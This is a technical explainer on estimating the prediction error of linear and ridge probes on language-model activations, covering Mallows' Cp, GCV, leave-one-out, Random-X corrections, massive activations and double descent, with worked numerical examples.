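
| Directions | Expected training error | Penalty | Fixed-X error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9σ² | 0.2σ² | 1.1σ² |
| 500 | 0.5σ² | 1.0σ² | 1.5σ² |
| 900 | 0.1σ² | 1.8σ² | 1.9σ² |

The extra 800 directions contain no signal. Adding them cuts the training error to a ninth of its value but raises the Fixed-X error by almost three quarters. The error on new sentences grows much faster, to about 10σ² at 900 directions if the inputs are normally distributed.

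In practice, extra directions usually carry some signal. Suppose that σ² = 0.4 and that the bias is 0.15 with 100 directions, 0.02 with 500 and zero with 900. The expected values are then:

| Directions | Training error | Penalty | Cp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 900 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Training error is lowest with 900 directions, while Cp is lowest with 100. The 500-direction probe has 0.13 less bias but 0.16 more variance, so its Fixed-X error is 0.03 higher.

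#### How far to trust a comparison

Mallows used a different scale. His statistic, Cp, divides the total squared training error by σ̂², subtracts n and adds 2p. An unbiased model scores about p, and adding a useless feature raises the score by about 1 on average, with a variance of about 2. Mallows therefore warned against reading much into differences of a few units. For the researcher, one unit is σ²/1,000 in mean squared error.

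He also advised against simply taking the model with the lowest score. In a data set with ten variables, 39 of the 58 subsets he examined were compatible with the data under a 90% confidence criterion. He calculated that, for a large sample with uncorrelated features, fitting least squares to the lowest-scoring subset could give an expected error (excluding noise) 65% higher than fitting it to every feature. This worst case occurs when every true weight is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, so that random error often determines which features stay.

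Cp is unbiased for each candidate specified in advance, but the lowest of several Cp values is usually too low on average (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016, *Excess Optimism*). Cp also estimates the average error over possible label sets rather than the error of the probe in hand. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* simulated 100 sets of labels for 200 transplant patients and fitted a logistic regression to each. The covariance-penalty estimate was negatively correlated with the true error across these fits, so it was a poor guide to which fits had low error.

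### Where the noise variance comes from

The penalty is proportional to σ², which the researcher rarely knows. With no bias, the expected sum of squared residuals is σ²(n − p), which gives the usual estimate:

σ̂² = (sum of squared residuals of the largest candidate)/(n − p)

Analysts usually estimate the noise variance from the largest candidate model because it should have the least bias. That model's own Cp then always equals p exactly, however badly it fits, so its Cp can't be used to detect its bias.

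Efron compared different sources for σ̂² on 20 simulated data sets of 20 points each, fitting a straight line to each. Cp estimated Fixed-X error with a mean squared error of 0.54 when σ̂² came from the line itself, 0.35 when it came from a quadratic, which was the correct choice, and 0.33 when it came from a fifth-degree polynomial. Cross-validation had a mean squared error of 1.60, partly because it estimates the error on new inputs. Efron saw this as a practical reason to prefer Cp for comparing models, though he called the evidence far from overwhelming.

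A larger model than necessary did no harm there because 14 residual degrees of freedom remained with the fifth-degree polynomial, and the penalty for a straight line was small. A probe with hundreds of directions has a much larger penalty, so errors in σ̂² matter more. With normal noise and no bias, the relative standard error of σ̂² is √(2/(n − p)):

| Directions in the largest candidate | n − p | Relative standard error of σ̂² |
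|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 5% |
| 500 | 500 | 6% |
| 900 | 100 | 14% |
| 990 | 10 | 45% |

In the example with σ² = 0.4, the penalties for 500 and 100 directions differ by 0.8σ̂². If σ̂² is estimated from the 900-direction probe, that difference has a standard error of about 0.045, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the two probes' Fixed-X errors. With the noise in the training errors included, Cp would be lower for the 500-direction probe roughly a quarter of the time, even though the 100-direction probe is better.

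Taking σ̂² from the 500-direction probe would make it steadier, but the bias of 0.02 would raise its expected value from 0.40 to 0.44. This would make the penalties slightly too large and favour smaller probes. As p approaches n, dividing by n − p magnifies both the noise and any remaining bias. Once the probe reproduces every label, the formula gives 0/0. This happens with the researcher's full activations, so she cannot use them to estimate σ².

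If two people independently label each sentence, the researcher can avoid the problem. Half the average squared difference between their labels estimates σ² without any model of the activations. She could then check whether the residuals of her largest probe are too big to be label noise.

If each claim's label never varies, as with Ying and colleagues' claims about capital cities, the correct penalty is zero. The usual σ̂² would still include the probe's bias as if it were noise, which would add a penalty. The total would then overestimate Fixed-X error and would not necessarily match the error on new claims.

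### When degrees of freedom exceed the number of parameters

Least squares with p parameters has p degrees of freedom, so people often read df as the number of parameters a method effectively uses. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2017), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, call this a flawed metaphor. This reading can be badly wrong when the labels help decide which features the model uses.

Their simplest case has two training examples and two features. Each feature is nonzero for only one example, so a model with both features would reproduce both labels. But the model is limited to one feature, so it uses the one that gives the smaller training error.

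Suppose both average labels equal a large number A and the noise is normal with variance 1. The model then fits the larger label exactly and predicts zero for the other. A tiny change in the noise can switch the choice, which moves one fitted value from zero to about A and the other from about A to zero. Since only the larger label has a nonzero fitted value:

df ≈ E[max(ε₁, ε₂) × (A + max(ε₁, ε₂))] ≈ 0.564A + 1

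For A = 10,000, this gives about 5,643 degrees of freedom for a model with one weight. Janson and colleagues found about 5,630 by simulation, with a standard error of 26.

The optimism theorem still holds. Summed over the two examples, the expected squared error is about 99,988,717 on the training labels and 100,000,003 on fresh ones. The gap of 11,286 is twice the degrees of freedom, as the theorem requires. It is far larger than the noise variance but only about 0.01% of the error.

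They also found the effect in more ordinary data, with 50 examples and 15 features. For several subset sizes, both choosing the best subset and adding features one at a time by forward stepwise regression gave more than 15 degrees of freedom, although using all 15 features gives exactly 15. They generated a few data sets before finding a clear case, so the example doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

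The theorem still holds because its proof uses only the covariances, not the number of parameters. The parameter count comes from the trace calculation for least squares, which assumes that H stays the same when the labels change. Patil and colleagues provide a safer interpretation of df as the number of features at which ordinary least squares would have the same Fixed-X optimism. For ridge with a fixed λ, H doesn't depend on the labels, so df never exceeds p and falls steadily as λ grows.

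Cp underestimates error when a researcher uses the labels to pick features but treats those features as fixed in advance. Suppose she tests 100 uncorrelated directions one at a time and keeps the one with the lowest training error. If the labels are pure noise, df is the expected value of the largest of 100 squared standard normal variables, which is about 7.7. Counting only her one weight would give a penalty of 0.002σ², but the correct penalty is about 0.015σ².

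In less simple cases, a researcher can estimate degrees of freedom by simulation, using the parametric bootstrap. She draws many sets of labels from a fitted model, repeats the whole search on each set, and calculates the covariance between the simulated labels and their fitted values. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* describes this method and warns that the resulting error estimate can be too low if the model that generates the labels is wrong. Generating the labels from a larger model can reduce that bias, but it makes the estimate more variable.

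## Estimating error on new inputs: leave-one-out, GCV and Random-X versions of Cp

Mallows' Cp estimates how well a probe would predict fresh labels for the researcher's own 1,000 sentences. An estimate for new sentences must also include excess bias and excess variance. She can estimate this error by leaving out each sentence in turn, or by adding a larger penalty to the training error than Cp does. For least squares with fewer features than sentences, both approaches need only one fit.

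### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out is K-fold cross-validation with K = n. The researcher fits a probe to 999 sentences, predicts the label of the remaining one, and repeats this for every sentence. The average squared error is an almost unbiased estimate of Random-X error. The small bias comes from fitting on 999 sentences instead of 1,000.

She doesn't need to fit 1,000 probes. Let zᵢ be the prediction for sentence i from the probe fitted without it. Suppose she changed the label yᵢ to zᵢ and refitted to all n sentences. The probe fitted without sentence i already matches that label exactly and already minimises the squared error on the other sentences, so the refit would give the same probe. Its fitted value at sentence i is zᵢ, and the hat matrix gives the same value as a weighted sum of labels:

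zᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼyⱼ + Hᵢᵢzᵢ = ŷᵢ − Hᵢᵢyᵢ + Hᵢᵢzᵢ

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and rearranging gives the leave-one-out shortcut:

yᵢ − zᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)

The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is called the leverage of sentence i. If the leverage is 0.9, a training residual of 0.1 becomes a left-out residual of 1.0. The leave-one-out error is the average of these squared residuals:

(1/n) Σ ((yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ))²

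The shortcut also works for ridge regression if the total penalty nλ stays the same when a sentence is removed. It does not account for choices the researcher made earlier by looking at the labels. If she picked 50 features for their correlation with all 1,000 labels, each left-out label has already influenced the probe that predicts it.

As with grouped folds, she should leave out related sentences together. By the same argument, the left-out residuals for a grammatical sentence and its shuffled copy are (I − G)⁻¹r, where r holds the pair's two training residuals and G is the pair's 2 × 2 block of the hat matrix.

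### GCV replaces each leverage with the average

Generalized cross-validation, or GCV, uses one leverage for every sentence. The leverages sum to the degrees of freedom, so their average is df/n:

GCV = training error/(1 − df/n)²

Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced GCV in 1978 for smoothing curves. For least squares, df = p, so the researcher needs only the training error and the ratio p/n to compute it. GCV equals the leave-one-out error when all leverages are the same, but the two can differ a lot when leverages vary.

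In the earlier example without bias, the expected training errors with 100, 500 and 900 directions were 0.9σ², 0.5σ² and 0.1σ². GCV divides these by 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which gives 1.11σ², 2.00σ² and 10.00σ².

### Adding the excess variance to Cp

Rosset and Tibshirani take a different route, which begins with the variance of the probe's output at a new input. Let M be the average of xxᵀ over the distribution of inputs. For least squares, the variance at a new input is:

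σ² × tr(E[(XᵀX)⁻¹]M)

If the inputs are normal with mean zero, E[(XᵀX)⁻¹] = M⁻¹/(n − p − 1). M cancels, which leaves a variance of σ²p/(n − p − 1). Subtracting the variance at the training inputs, σ²p/n, gives the excess variance:

V⁺ = (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

Because M cancels, the scale of the features and the correlations between them do not affect the excess variance. The formula also holds when the true average is not linear.

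RCp is Cp plus this term:

RCp = training error + (σ²p/n) × (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1))

If the probe has no bias, the expected total simplifies to σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), which is the exact Random-X error for normal inputs. In the example:

| Directions | Fixed-X error | Excess variance | Random-X error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10σ² | 0.01σ² | 1.11σ² |
| 500 | 1.50σ² | 0.50σ² | 2.00σ² |
| 900 | 1.90σ² | 8.19σ² | 10.09σ² |

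The same formula shows that cross-validation with few folds overestimates error when p is large. Five-fold cross-validation fits each probe on 800 sentences, so with 500 directions its expected estimate is (799/299)σ² = 2.67σ², a third above the error of a probe fitted on all 1,000. With 100 directions it is 1.14σ², close to the correct 1.11σ². With 900 directions, least squares on 800 sentences has no unique solution.

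### Where Cp starts to mislead

Without bias, the Fixed-X error is roughly 1 − (p/n)² times the Random-X error. For n = 1,000, Cp therefore underestimates Random-X error by about 1% with 100 directions, 9% with 300, 25% with 500 and 81% with 900. The excess variance reaches a tenth of the noise variance at about 270 directions and equals it at about 618.

When she chooses a probe, she needs to know how much variance each extra direction adds. In Fixed-X error, one more direction always adds σ²/n. In Random-X error, it adds about 1.2 times that amount at 100 directions, 4 times at 500 and 103 times at 900. A direction can therefore remove enough bias to lower Cp and still make predictions on new sentences worse.

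The earlier example with bias had σ² = 0.4 and biases of 0.15, 0.02 and zero. Suppose that the directions are normal and uncorrelated, and that the true average is linear in all 900. The signal that a smaller probe misses then acts as extra label noise, and the expected values are:

| Directions | Cp | Random-X error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 900 | 0.76 | 4.04 |

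Cp is almost the same for the 100-direction and 500-direction probes, but the larger probe is clearly worse on new sentences. If the smaller probe's bias were higher, between 0.18 and about 0.35, Cp would on average favour the larger probe even though the smaller one would still do better on new sentences.

### When the noise variance is unknown

To use RCp, the researcher needs to know σ². If she estimates it separately for each probe, as the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, the formula becomes:

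Sp = (sum of squared residuals) × (n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1))

Rosset and Tibshirani point out that this is exactly the Sp criterion that John Tukey proposed in 1967. When n is large and p is not too close to n, Sp is almost the same as GCV, which is training error divided by (1 − p/n)². GCV can therefore be seen as RCp with an estimated noise variance.

Estimating σ² makes the criterion much noisier. If σ² is known, the only random part of RCp is the training error. Sp multiplies the training error by about 1/(1 − p/n)², so its variance is about 1/(1 − p/n)⁴ times that of RCp, or 16 times at p/n = 0.5. If the noise is normal, the standard deviation with 500 directions rises from 0.03σ² to 0.13σ², around a mean of 2.00σ². With 900 directions, Sp has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ², but this would rarely change the ranking because the 900-direction probe is so much worse than the others.

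The accuracy of RCp depends on how accurate the researcher's value of σ² is. A 5% error in σ² shifts RCp by 0.075σ² with 500 directions and by 0.5σ² with 900.

### Estimating the excess bias

RCp corrects for excess variance but not excess bias. If the labels never vary for a given input, σ² is zero, so RCp equals the training error.

Sp and GCV include a rough correction for bias, because they multiply the whole training error. For large n, the expected value of Sp is approximately:

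σ²/(1 − p/n) + B/(1 − p/n)²

With 500 directions, Sp therefore counts the training-input bias B four times. Rosset and Tibshirani see no general reason for the bias on new inputs to be larger by this factor. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) gives one case where the factor is correct. If the features are jointly normal and the true average is linear in a larger set of them, the excess bias is proportional to the same quantity as the variance part of the optimism. This is why GCV also works in the example with bias, where dividing the training errors of 0.51, 0.22 and 0.04 by the usual factors gives 0.63, 0.88 and 4.00.

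RCp⁺ estimates the excess bias from the leave-one-out residuals instead. At a training sentence, the expected squared residual is the squared bias plus (1 − Hᵢᵢ)σ². Subtracting the noise part leaves an estimate of the squared bias, and leaving the sentence out would multiply that bias by 1/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)². The estimated increase, averaged over sentences, is:

B̂⁺ = (1/n) Σ [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − (1 − Hᵢᵢ)σ²] × [1/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)² − 1]

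RCp⁺ is RCp plus B̂⁺. It keeps leave-one-out's estimate of bias but replaces the variance part with its theoretical average. The gain is limited because, for a given set of inputs, RCp⁺ and leave-one-out differ by a constant, so label noise affects them equally. Unlike leave-one-out, RCp⁺ also requires σ² and inputs for which the formula for V⁺ holds.

### Which criterion did best in simulations

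Rosset and Tibshirani compared the criteria on simulated data sets of 100 examples, with 50 or 10 features. The features were normal, uniform or long-tailed (a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom), and always formed five highly correlated blocks. The true average response was either the sum of the features or a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which a linear fit cannot capture. With 10 features, they made this nonlinear signal extremely strong. They repeated each setting 5,000 times and measured each criterion's mean squared error as an estimate of the Random-X error.

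| Features | True average | Most accurate | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Linear | RCp, by a wide margin | RCp biased with long-tailed inputs, but still the most accurate |
| 50 | Nonlinear | Sp | RCp worst, with up to 10 times the error of leave-one-out |
| 10 | Linear | RCp did well with all three input types | None notable |
| 10 | Extremely nonlinear | Leave-one-out and RCp⁺, almost equal, with normal inputs | RCp failed completely, and Sp was badly biased with normal inputs |

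When the true relationship was linear and there were 50 features, RCp had between a fifth and a third of the error of the other criteria. That advantage depended on knowing σ² and on the probe having no bias. With 50 features and normal or uniform inputs, RCp⁺ improved on leave-one-out by only 0.1% to 0.7%, so it is rarely worth the extra assumptions.

Sp did better than its derivation would suggest. With 50 features and a nonlinear truth, it was the most accurate criterion even for long-tailed inputs, where its bias added less error than the extra variance of leave-one-out did. Its failure with 10 features probably came from uneven leverages. A linear fit approximates the absolute values worst at extreme inputs, which also have the highest leverage. Leave-one-out magnifies the residuals at these inputs the most, while Sp magnifies all residuals equally.

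These results concern how accurately a criterion estimates error, not how well it selects the best probe. A criterion that underestimates error by the same amount for every probe would still rank the probes correctly. Rosset and Tibshirani left comparing how well the criteria select models to future work.

### Predictive degrees of freedom

Luan and colleagues tested the choice of model as well, using a version of degrees of freedom designed for new inputs. For any linear method, the prediction at a new input x₀ is a weighted sum of the training labels. Let h₀ be the vector of weights, so that the prediction has variance σ²‖h₀‖². The predictive degrees of freedom are:

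df_R = tr(H) + (n/2) × (E‖h₀‖² − tr(HᵀH)/n)

The term in brackets is the excess variance divided by σ². With this definition, Random-X optimism equals the excess bias plus 2σ² × df_R/n, so the variance part has the same form as the penalty in Cp.

For least squares with normal inputs, the average of df_R is (p/2)(1 + n/(n − p − 1)), which is about 106, 751 and 4,995 for the probes with 100, 500 and 900 directions. Adding one direction raises df_R by about 1.1 at 100 directions, 2.5 at 500 and 52 at 900, while the classical degrees of freedom always rise by 1.

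Patil and colleagues extend the idea to any prediction method, including random forests, by matching the method's Random-X optimism to that of least squares. One of their two versions includes bias. They calculate the degrees of freedom from an estimate of prediction error, so their measure is useful for comparing the complexity of different methods but cannot replace leave-one-out as an estimate of error.

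#### A correction near p = n

Luan and colleagues arrived at the same excess-bias estimate as RCp⁺ and found that it can fail when p is close to n. The leverages are then near 1, and the factors 1/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)² become huge and unstable, which can make the estimated excess bias so negative that the estimated total error is negative too. Their simplest correction replaces a negative estimate of excess bias with zero. In 500 simulated data sets of 50 examples, the corrected criterion had a slight upward bias near p = n but varied much less than leave-one-out. Away from p = n, the two gave very similar estimates.

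They also tested it on real data by predicting cancer mortality in US counties from 22 variables. They used 598 counties to estimate σ² and the covariance of the inputs, and to fix the order in which variables entered the model. They then drew training sets of 150 or 40 counties from the remainder 1,000 times and let each criterion choose the number of variables. The table compares each choice with the best choice on the test counties, where 1.00 is a perfect match. BIC is a classical criterion whose penalty per variable grows with the logarithm of n.

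| Criterion | Model size, n = 150 | Test error, n = 150 | Model size, n = 40 | Test error, n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Cp | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| Five-fold | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| BIC | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.30 |

The pattern fits the theory. With 150 counties, p/n never exceeded 0.15, and Cp chose too many variables but this added little error. With 40 counties, p/n could reach 0.55, and the models that Cp chose had an average error 47% above the best. The corrected criterion did best there, but it used data from the 598 other counties, which leave-one-out did not need.

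### Whether activations meet the assumptions

The formula for V⁺ doesn't strictly require normal inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani proved a large-sample version for features that are linear combinations of independent variables with the same distribution. In their simulations, the formula was also very accurate for uniform inputs that didn't meet this condition. For inputs with both long tails and strong dependence between features, the excess variance was considerably higher than the formula gives.

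Language models produce extreme activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes "massive activations" as a handful of coordinates that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position and barely change across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, once such an activation appears, the whole vector at that token keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. In the 160M- and 290M-parameter models of *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), the massive activation sat in a fixed dimension at the start token.

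A coordinate that is huge but nearly constant does not have a long tail across sentences. If the extreme values stay at the start token, a probe that reads the last token avoids them, but one that averages over tokens includes them. Suppose one coordinate is 1,200 at the start token and near zero at the others. Its average is about 100 for a sentence of twelve tokens, 200 for six and 400 for three. The averaged coordinate then depends mainly on sentence length, and a few very short sentences would give it a long tail.

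Some models also have outlier dimensions, which have large values at many tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as a separate phenomenon. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) found one that persisted across the layers of a Transformer, so choosing another layer may not avoid it.

The size of the outliers depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In layers with very large activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance. Such uneven variance is harmless for least squares if it only reflects the scale of a dimension, because M cancels, but not if it comes from a few extreme sentences. When a dimension is large in one sentence and near zero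 in the others, the probe can use that dimension's weight to fit that sentence's label, and the sentence's leverage approaches 1.

Direct tests for normality don't settle which case applies. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a normality test, although it lists six that pass, which would make 33 layers. The distribution in its example of a failing layer has two peaks, which is a different departure from normality than a long tail. In a small model studied in *Sliding Networks* (2026), the activations between blocks looked roughly normal, while values inside the first block had very long tails. That study measured the spread across the coordinates of one vector, but the excess variance depends on the spread across sentences.

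#### Checking the leverages

The researcher can check the leverages of her own activations without using the labels. With normal inputs, 1,000 sentences and 500 directions, the leverages have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.022. A much wider spread is a reason to be cautious about RCp, Sp and GCV.

For example, suppose half her sentences have a leverage of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average leverage is still 0.5 and, without bias, the expected training error is 0.5σ², so GCV still gives 2.00σ². The expected leave-one-out error is the average of σ²/(1 − Hᵢᵢ), which is (1.25σ² + 5σ²)/2 = 3.13σ². If the sentences are independent draws, the leave-one-out figure is more reliable.

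*ROTI-GCV* (Luo, Li and Sur, 2024) proves that GCV for ridge regression can stay biased however large the sample, for a class of inputs that includes long-tailed and dependent examples. Its replacement fits ridge probes at several penalties, uses their training errors to estimate the strength of the signal and the noise, and then calculates the error on new inputs from a formula. The basic version assumes that the signal has no special relation to the leading principal components. This assumption often fails in practice, so the paper also provides a version for signals that line up with those components.

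Dependence between sentences has to be checked separately, because leverages can be equal even when sentences are dependent. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) showed in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* that GCV fails to predict the error on new inputs when examples are correlated. They derived a corrected version that assumes the label noise has the same correlations as the inputs. If the researcher knows which sentences are related, leaving out whole groups of related sentences avoids that assumption.

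If she has a good estimate of σ², she can also replace the normal formula with a direct calculation. Rosset and Tibshirani suggest using extra inputs without labels to estimate the excess variance, much as Luan and colleagues used their 598 counties. This suits probing well, because running a model on 50,000 more sentences of the same kind requires no labelling. She averages xxᵀ over those sentences to estimate M, and the excess variance for her own training set is:

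σ² × (tr((XᵀX)⁻¹M) − p/n)

This calculation accounts for long tails if the extra sentences include enough extreme cases. It leaves out the excess bias, which requires labels to estimate.

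## Tuning a probe when activations have more dimensions than there are labels

Mallows' Cp and the other corrections for least squares require fewer features than sentences, so the researcher cut her activations to 100, 500 or 900 directions. If she keeps all 4,096 dimensions, least squares can fit her 1,000 labels exactly at every layer. The training error is then zero and the degrees of freedom equal n, as with any interpolator, so Cp is 2σ² at all 32 layers.

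She can still use GCV to distinguish the layers if she treats least squares as the limit of ridge regression as λ shrinks to zero. Many weight vectors reproduce the labels, and this limit gives the shortest one.

### GCV for ridge regression

At λ = 0, GCV divides a training error of zero by (1 − 1,000/1,000)², which is 0/0. To find the limit, let dⱼ be the eigenvalues of the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix XXᵀ/n. They are the same as the nonzero eigenvalues of the activation covariance XᵀX/n. Let uⱼ be the matching eigenvectors, and let aⱼ = uⱼ·y be the component of the labels along uⱼ. Ridge regression multiplies each component by dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ), which leaves a residual of aⱼλ/(dⱼ + λ). Therefore:

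Training error = (1/n) Σ aⱼ²λ²/(dⱼ + λ)²

1 − df/n = (1/n) Σ λ/(dⱼ + λ)

GCV divides the first quantity by the square of the second. Both the numerator and the denominator then contain λ², which cancels:

GCV = [(1/n) Σ aⱼ²/(dⱼ + λ)²] / [(1/n) Σ 1/(dⱼ + λ)]²

This expression is finite at λ = 0 as long as no eigenvalue is zero. For example, suppose there are two sentences, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and both aⱼ² equal 1. At λ = 0.01, the training error is 0.000052 and (1 − df/n)² is 0.000038, so GCV is about 1.36. The formula also gives 1.36 at λ = 0.

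The same cancellation works for leave-one-out cross-validation, which is safer when leverages vary a lot. If A = XXᵀ/n + λI, the left-out residual for sentence i is the i-th entry of A⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of A⁻¹.

Standardising the activations subtracts each dimension's mean, which makes one of the 1,000 eigenvalues zero. The researcher should centre the labels too and drop that eigenvalue from both sums, which counts the intercept as one degree of freedom. If she leaves it in, the training error still goes to zero as λ shrinks, but 1 − df/n can't fall below 1/1,000. GCV then also goes to zero, so minimising it always selects the smallest penalty.

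### Choosing λ and the layer

For each layer, the procedure is:

1. Standardise the activations and compute XXᵀ/n.
2. Find its eigenvalues dⱼ and eigenvectors uⱼ.
3. Compute aⱼ = uⱼ·y for each eigenvector.
4. Calculate GCV for every λ on the grid.
5. Keep the λ with the lowest GCV.

She then compares the lowest values across layers. The eigenvalues don't depend on λ, so her 320 candidates need only 32 decompositions. Five-fold cross-validation can use the same shortcut but needs a separate decomposition for each fold, or 160 in total. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used one decomposition to evaluate many penalties on data sets of up to 75,750 images.

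To see how GCV and the covariance penalty differ, suppose that 100 directions at one layer have a variance of 10 and the other 3,996 have a variance of 0.1. The average label is linear in the 100 large directions and has a variance of 0.6, and σ² is 0.4. A probe that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. If the activations are normal, large-sample formulas give these values:

| λ | Degrees of freedom | Training error | Fixed-X error (training error + 2σ² × df/n) | GCV and Random-X error |
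|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 790 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 336 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 84 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Both criteria favour λ = 1 here, but the covariance penalty requires σ² and GCV does not. Suppose a second layer has 4,096 directions of equal variance, with the same amount of signal spread evenly over them. With λ near zero, its Fixed-X error is also 0.80, but its Random-X error is 0.98. The best λ lowers the Random-X error only to 0.92. GCV would correctly favour the first layer by a wide margin.

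#### Why new sentences can have the lower error

In the first three rows, Random-X error is lower than Fixed-X error, which cannot happen for least squares with a unique solution. Rosset and Tibshirani showed that a large ridge penalty can make the variance lower at new inputs than at training inputs. With thousands of dimensions, this can happen with almost no penalty. The probe reproduces all the label noise at its training sentences, so its variance there is σ² = 0.40. At a new sentence, the noise affects the output only through that sentence's similarity to the training sentences, and the variance there is 0.17.

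The effect of a large penalty also grows with the number of dimensions. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulation, the ratio of the two variances approached about 0.75. The same formula gives 0.20 for 1,000 sentences and 4,096 independent normal dimensions of equal variance.

They also proved that variance at new inputs never rises as λ increases, so any increase in Random-X error at large penalties must come from bias. At λ = 10, the penalty shrinks the useful weights so much that excess bias outweighs the lower variance, and Random-X error is again higher than Fixed-X error.

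### Why a probe that fits every label can still predict

The first layer's error of 0.57 with λ near zero is much better than the 1.00 of a probe that always outputs zero, even though the probe has fitted all the label noise. Wei and colleagues explain such results using an effective penalty κ, which solves:

1 = λ/κ + (1/n) Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ)

Here vᵢ is the variance of the activations along direction i in the whole population of sentences. On average, a ridge probe fitted to n sentences with penalty λ has the same weights as one fitted to unlimited data with the larger penalty κ. When p is greater than n, κ stays above zero even if λ is zero.

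In the example, κ is about 0.34 when λ is near zero. The probe keeps 10/10.34, or 97%, of the true weight on each large direction, but would keep only 23% of any weight on a small one. It fits much of the label noise using the 3,996 small directions, which affect its predictions for new sentences less. If all the directions had equal variance, the probe would shrink the useful ones as much as the rest.

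The effective penalty also explains the form of GCV. For large n, κ/λ is approximately 1/(1 − df/n), so GCV multiplies the training error by about (κ/λ)². The researcher can estimate this ratio from her activations without knowing vᵢ.

#### Double descent

As a probe with no penalty keeps more dimensions, its error on new inputs often shows double descent: it falls at first, climbs to a peak when the number of dimensions p is near the number of labels n, and then falls again. When p is close to n, some eigenvalues of the training activations are close to zero, and fitting noise along those directions takes very large weights. Once p is well above n, the smallest nonzero eigenvalues are larger, and a shorter weight vector can reproduce the labels.

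Patil and colleagues illustrate it with 100 examples and between 1 and 300 features. They use least squares for up to 100 features and, beyond that, the exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm. The true average response is nonlinear, so extra features help the linear model approximate it. The lowest error comes from a model with more than 100 features. Classical degrees of freedom rise to 100 and stay there, so they cannot explain why this model predicts better than one near the peak in error.

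Their alternative is to ask how many features ordinary least squares would need to have the same Random-X optimism. With normal features and a correct linear model, the answer is the value of d that solves:

d/n + d/(n − d − 1) = Random-X optimism/σ²

Patil and colleagues call the solution the Random-X degrees of freedom, which is always between 0 and n − 1. The "emergent" version uses the real labels and includes bias. The "intrinsic" version replaces the labels with pure noise and measures only how much the method overfits. For ridge regression, the intrinsic version falls steadily as λ grows and never exceeds the emergent version.

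For the researcher's 1,000 sentences, the intrinsic version is easy to calculate if the activations are normal with equal variance in every direction:

| Directions | Classical degrees of freedom | Random-X error on pure noise | Intrinsic Random-X degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 2.00σ² | 500 |
| 900 | 900 | 10.09σ² | 900 |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 11.10σ² | 910 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.00σ² | 585 |
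| 4,096 | 1,000 | 1.32σ² | 462 |

A probe on all 4,096 dimensions therefore overfits noise slightly less than least squares on 500 dimensions does. This comparison covers only noise. The shortest exact fit also shrinks useful weights, and in the evenly spread example, the resulting bias accounts for most of the error above σ².

The emergent version requires an estimate of prediction error and a value for σ². Patil and colleagues suggest using the error of the best available model for σ².

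They also point out that when p is much larger than n, the best λ can be zero or negative, because κ already provides enough shrinkage. The researcher's grid should therefore include very small penalties, and she should extend the grid if the lowest GCV is at its edge.

### How GCV performed on image networks

Wei and colleagues tested GCV on features from ResNets (a family of image classifiers) with 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers. They used the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, Flowers-102 and Food-101 data sets. Some networks had random weights, and others had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

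Most of the tests used the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its parameters (ResNet-101 has 44 million) as an image's features, rather than activations. Wei and colleagues fitted ridge regression to these features for a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, then compared GCV with the squared error on other images. More than 90% of GCV's predictions were within 0.09 of the actual error in both absolute and relative terms. GCV was nearly perfect for large penalties and slightly less accurate for small ones.

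They compared it with two other predictors. One used the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n, as many theoretical bounds do. The other used the eigenvalues and two constants, for the strengths of the signal and the noise. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the actual error across sample sizes and penalties.

| Data and network | GCV | Eigenvalues | Weight length |
|---|---|---|---|
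| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 with random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, trained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, trained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, trained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |
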